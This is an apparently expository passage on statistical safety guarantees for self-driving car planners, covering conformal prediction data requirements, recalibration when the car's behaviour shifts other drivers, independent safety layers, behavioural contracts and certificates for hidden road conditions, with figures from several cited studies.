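The lower bound applies to methods that assume nothing about how behaviour is distributed. A method that assumes the distribution has a particular shape, such as a bell curve, can work with less data, but its guarantee then depends on that assumption. A dataset too small to measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ is also too small to check the assumed shape that far into the tail.

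### Conformal prediction

Many recent planners use *conformal prediction*, which turns a predictor's past errors into a guarantee without assuming any shape for them. It works with any predictor, including a neural network:

1. Engineers set aside K recorded encounters that the predictor has not trained on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, they calculate an error, such as the greatest distance between the predicted and actual paths.
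3. They sort the errors and take the one with rank (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.
4. On the road, the planner stays outside a tube of that radius around each predicted path.

With 19 calibration cases and a δ of 10%, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the second-largest error. If the new encounter comes from the same source as those 19, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, which gives the 90% guarantee. Statisticians call the same-source condition *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information.

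For a δ of 1%, the same 19 cases would give a rank of 20, and there is no twentieth error. The method then returns an infinite radius, as Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set out in their description of it. A finite radius requires

K ≥ 1/δ − 1

This is 9 cases for a δ of 10%, 999 for 0.1%, and 99,999,999 for 10⁻⁸.

A hundred million ten-second cases would fill about 278,000 hours, which is less than Waymo already has. The estimate of trillions of kilometres is much larger because it is for a different guarantee. The conformal guarantee is an average over all situations. Suppose 99% of encounters are easy and the prediction never fails in them, while the other 1% are merges in which it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, so the guarantee holds for a δ of 0.001, even though the failure rate in merges is 100 times higher. Cheng and colleagues' tubes,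 by contrast, had to fit each kind of situation separately.

With the minimum number of cases, the radius is also the largest error in the whole dataset. If one driver in 100 million cut across three lanes, the planner would have to leave room for that around every car. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With the minimum number of cases, there is a 37% chance that the set contains no large enough error, so that the true risk is above δ. To be 95% sure that the risk is no higher than δ, engineers need about three times as many cases. Consecutive stretches of one drive are not independent, so 278,000 hours of recordings contain fewer independent cases than the calculation assumes.

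*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem for controllers that learn about random disturbances from data. Its first method can require so many samples that the computation becomes burdensome. For a restricted class of barrier functions, the paper uses scenario optimisation to reduce the number of samples needed.

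### A planner with three ways to bound prediction errors

Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, built a highway planner around this kind of guarantee. From more than 140,000 three-second paths recorded on US Highway 101, they found 17 typical paths such that every recorded path was close to at least one of them. A neural network uses the positions of the surrounding cars to predict which of the 17 a driver might take, and the planner avoids all of those. The dangerous error is leaving out the path the driver takes. The researchers bounded the probability of this error in three ways.

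- *Post-bloating* runs the network on recordings it has not trained on, then lowers the score that each typical path needs until the network leaves out none of the paths in those recordings.
- The second method uses the network's last hidden layer as input to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier for which a similar bound is available.
- The third is conformal prediction, applied to the network's score for each path.

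With 63,786 recordings, post-bloating guaranteed with 99% confidence that the error rate was below 0.039%. The rate on separate data was 0.016%. For every dataset except the smallest, the guaranteed rate was close to 25 divided by the number of recordings. If that ratio held, guaranteeing an error rate below 10⁻⁸ would take about 2.5 billion recordings.

Conformal prediction's error rates were close to the guaranteed rates but slightly higher at every level. On separate data, the error rate was 1.07% for a guaranteed 1%, and 0.06% for a guaranteed 0.04%. For the rare paths among the 17, the margin on the network's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was as wide as 0.995. With a margin that wide, the path counts as possible almost all the time.

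Chen and colleagues then simulated 1,000 drives of 20 seconds among three to seven other cars. There were 27 collisions, 20 of them from behind. The simulated drivers took only paths that the network had predicted were possible, so unpredicted behavior did not cause the collisions. In almost all of them, other cars had surrounded the self-driving car and left it no safe path. The researchers consider such situations unrealistic because their simulated drivers moved more randomly than real ones. Even so, a bound on prediction errors limits collisions only if the planner can always find a path that avoids every predicted path of the other cars.

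They also point out that a manoeuvre the network failed to predict does not necessarily lead to a crash. If only one missed manoeuvre in 1,000 led to a collision, a δ of 10⁻⁵ for the predictions would be enough for a collision risk of 10⁻⁸. This is probably the best reason to think that Cheng and colleagues' target is too strict for a predictor. But engineers would need to know the actual ratio, and the most important missed manoeuvres are sudden moves towards the ego vehicle. Chen and colleagues leave the relationship between prediction errors and crashes to further research.

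### When the car's own driving changes the errors

Exchangeability fails when the ego vehicle changes how it drives, because other drivers react to the change. Engineers calibrate the radius on errors recorded with one planner. When the planner starts using that radius, it leaves more room and other drivers respond differently, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Recalibrating changes the radius, which changes the planner's behaviour again.

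Binny and Dixit repeat the cycle until the radius settles. After each round they collect new encounters and move the radius most of the way to its new value. In one version they also retrain the predictor. They tested this in simulations of two and three vehicles crossing paths:

| Vehicles and method | Allowed share of positions outside the tube | Actual share | Collisions | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
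| Two, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated and retrained | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, recalibrated and retrained | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration made the ego vehicle so cautious in a scenario with two vehicles that it sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, all using conformal prediction, four times as many positions fell outside the tube as allowed. So engineers can't assume that any error in a calibration from before the change will be toward caution.

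Repeated calibration has been proven to settle only if each change in the radius leads to a smaller change in the next one. With three vehicles, the version without retraining began to drift again when the researchers ran it for longer. The guarantee also applies only once the radius has settled, so it does not cover the encounters used to reach that point.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, cover those encounters by widening the tube before each change:

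new radius = measured radius + β × (largest change in the ego vehicle's controls)

Here β limits how far another road user's path can shift when the ego vehicle's controls change. Suppose a planner uses a radius of 2 metres, but 0.8 metres would be enough for the latest recordings, and each metre taken off the radius could shift a pedestrian's path by up to half a metre. The planner then reduces the radius to 1.2 metres. This cut of 0.8 metres could shift the path by up to 0.4 metres, so the new radius covers the 0.8 metres required by the recordings plus 0.4 metres for the shift.

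In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this kept the pedestrian inside the tube at the required 90% rate in every round, while the tube's radius shrank to about 0.78. When they recalibrated without the extra allowance, the tube almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path in the early rounds.

The proof requires an initial radius that is known to be safe and a β that holds for every driver. Such a β is hard to find at a merge, where a driver may hold speed if the ego vehicle creeps forward one metre but brake if it creeps forward one and a half. A small change in the controls then causes a large change in the driver's path, so β would have to be very large and the radius could hardly shrink. The method also fixes the ego vehicle's controls for a whole encounter, whereas a real planner keeps revising them.

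The car's model of itself has the same circular problem. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which the controller used for calibration always stays safe. The model's errors during calibration set the margin for a control barrier function, and the resulting controller can then leave the safe region. This happens because the model has the direction of the control backwards, so a larger margin makes the controller push harder the wrong way. They again address the problem by limiting how much the error can grow with each update.

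Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the change depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a network to generate artificial encounters for any density, calibrate on those, and widen the tube to allow for the difference between artificial and real traffic. The guarantee holds only if the limit they set on that difference is correct. Another option is to adjust the radius after every miss, but Rahaman and colleagues point out that this guarantees only an average over time. A car could stay within a 10% limit on misses even if all of them happened at junctions.

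These methods restore the guarantee at thresholds of around 10%. They widen the tube, but none of them reduces the number of recordings needed for a δ of 10⁻⁸.

### Safety layers that fail independently

Engineers rarely rely on a single component to achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁸. If two layers each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues accept this argument for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. Two predictors trained on similar recordings will tend to miss the same rare swerve. If the second fails in only 10% of the cases where the first does, they fail together once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent.

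*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that a self-driving car's safety is very sensitive to the reliability of its driving policy, and that demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ may be very hard. It notes that various researchers propose adding a safety monitor for this reason. The study assumes failure rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for the planner and monitor combined, so it does not show that a monitor can achieve those rates.

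A monitor that uses no learned probabilities, such as one based on a worst-case tube, is more likely to fail independently of the planner, because it can handle a rare swerve within its limits. But it may still share sensors with the planner. Independent layers answer the objection only as far as engineers can show that the layers fail separately. Measuring how often both fail at once takes as much data as measuring any other event that rare.

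### Behavioural contracts

Cheng and colleagues propose *assume-guarantee contracts*, in which the ego vehicle guarantees certain behavior as long as other drivers stay within stated limits. Under one such contract, a driver must not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies on similar limits. The planner rules out some paths completely and learns only what drivers usually do within the rest, so it no longer needs a probability for every possible path.

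The contract assumes that drivers "must surely obey" it, but a driver can break it by accident, for instance by yielding, then looking down at a phone and letting the car roll forward. Showing that the rate of such violations is below 10⁻⁸ again requires hundreds of millions of observations.

Contracts do make the observations easier to collect. Whether a driver broke a written rule is a yes-or-no question, so engineers can pool every merge on record instead of fitting a separate tube to each kind of traffic. About 300 million merges without a breach would give 95% confidence that breaches occur in fewer than 1 in 100 million merges, if the recorded merges were independent and typical of those the car will meet. That is a huge number, but it is much more realistic than trillions of kilometres, so contracts meet part of the objection. Cheng and colleagues describe their proposal as "trading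 one challenge for another" and leave it to future work.

### Certificates for risks the sensors miss

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) addresses the problem that recorded drivers may have reacted to something the sensors did not record. Suppose half of all roads are icy, and drivers brake hard on ice and gently elsewhere. Gentle braking slows a car by 2 m/s each second on a dry road and by 0.5 m/s on ice. The recordings show gentle braking only on dry roads, so a model trained on them will predict that it always slows the car by 2 m/s each second. A self-driving car that can't detect ice and brakes gently on every road will slow by only 1.25 m/s each second on average.

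The method uses *causal reinforcement learning*, which corrects for such hidden influences, to estimate, for each possible action, the probability that the car will stay safe until the end of the drive. The car may take an action only if this probability is at least as high as the average over the actions a default policy would choose. At least one action is always allowed, because the safest action's probability cannot be below the average.

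In a simple simulation of a car obeying speed limits on roads of varying slipperiness, the method kept the risk over ten steps within the allowed 20%, while a barrier function based directly on the recorded statistics exceeded that limit. But the method started with an unbiased estimate of the safety probabilities, so the simulation did not test whether it could learn them from recordings.

The proof also assumes that the hidden factor depends only on what the car can observe at that moment. But an aggressive driver usually stays aggressive for the whole encounter, so the driver's past behaviour provides information beyond current positions and speeds. The certificate would not cover such a driver unless the observed state included some record of that behaviour.

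Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, consider pedestrians who may step out from behind a parked truck. They simulate many drives from each position and speed, and record the share S that end without a collision. While driving, the car looks up S and chooses its acceleration so that

rate of change of S ≥ −0.2 × (S − (1 − δ))

With a δ of 10%, a car that is 95% safe may let S fall by up to one percentage point per second. At 85%, it must raise S by at least one point per second. The car therefore slows down as it approaches the truck, then speeds up once clearing the crossing is safer than stopping.

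In the three settings in the paper's main text, the car avoided a collision in 98% to 100% of simulated trials, with 50 trials per setting and the allowed collision risk δ set at 5% or 10%. It took 11 to 27 seconds, compared with 23 to 55 seconds for a controller that braked whenever it detected any hidden risk. Fifty trials is a small sample even for limits this high, since one collision in 50 is compatible with a true risk of 9%, more than the 5% that one setting allowed.

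The pedestrians in the test walked at exactly 1 m/s and appeared at intervals drawn from a known distribution. The certificate used the same speed and distribution to calculate S. Wang and colleagues could lower δ to 10⁻⁸ by running more simulations, without collecting more road data. But the guarantee would be only as accurate as the assumed arrival times, and engineers would need data from real streets to know how often a child runs out from behind a truck.
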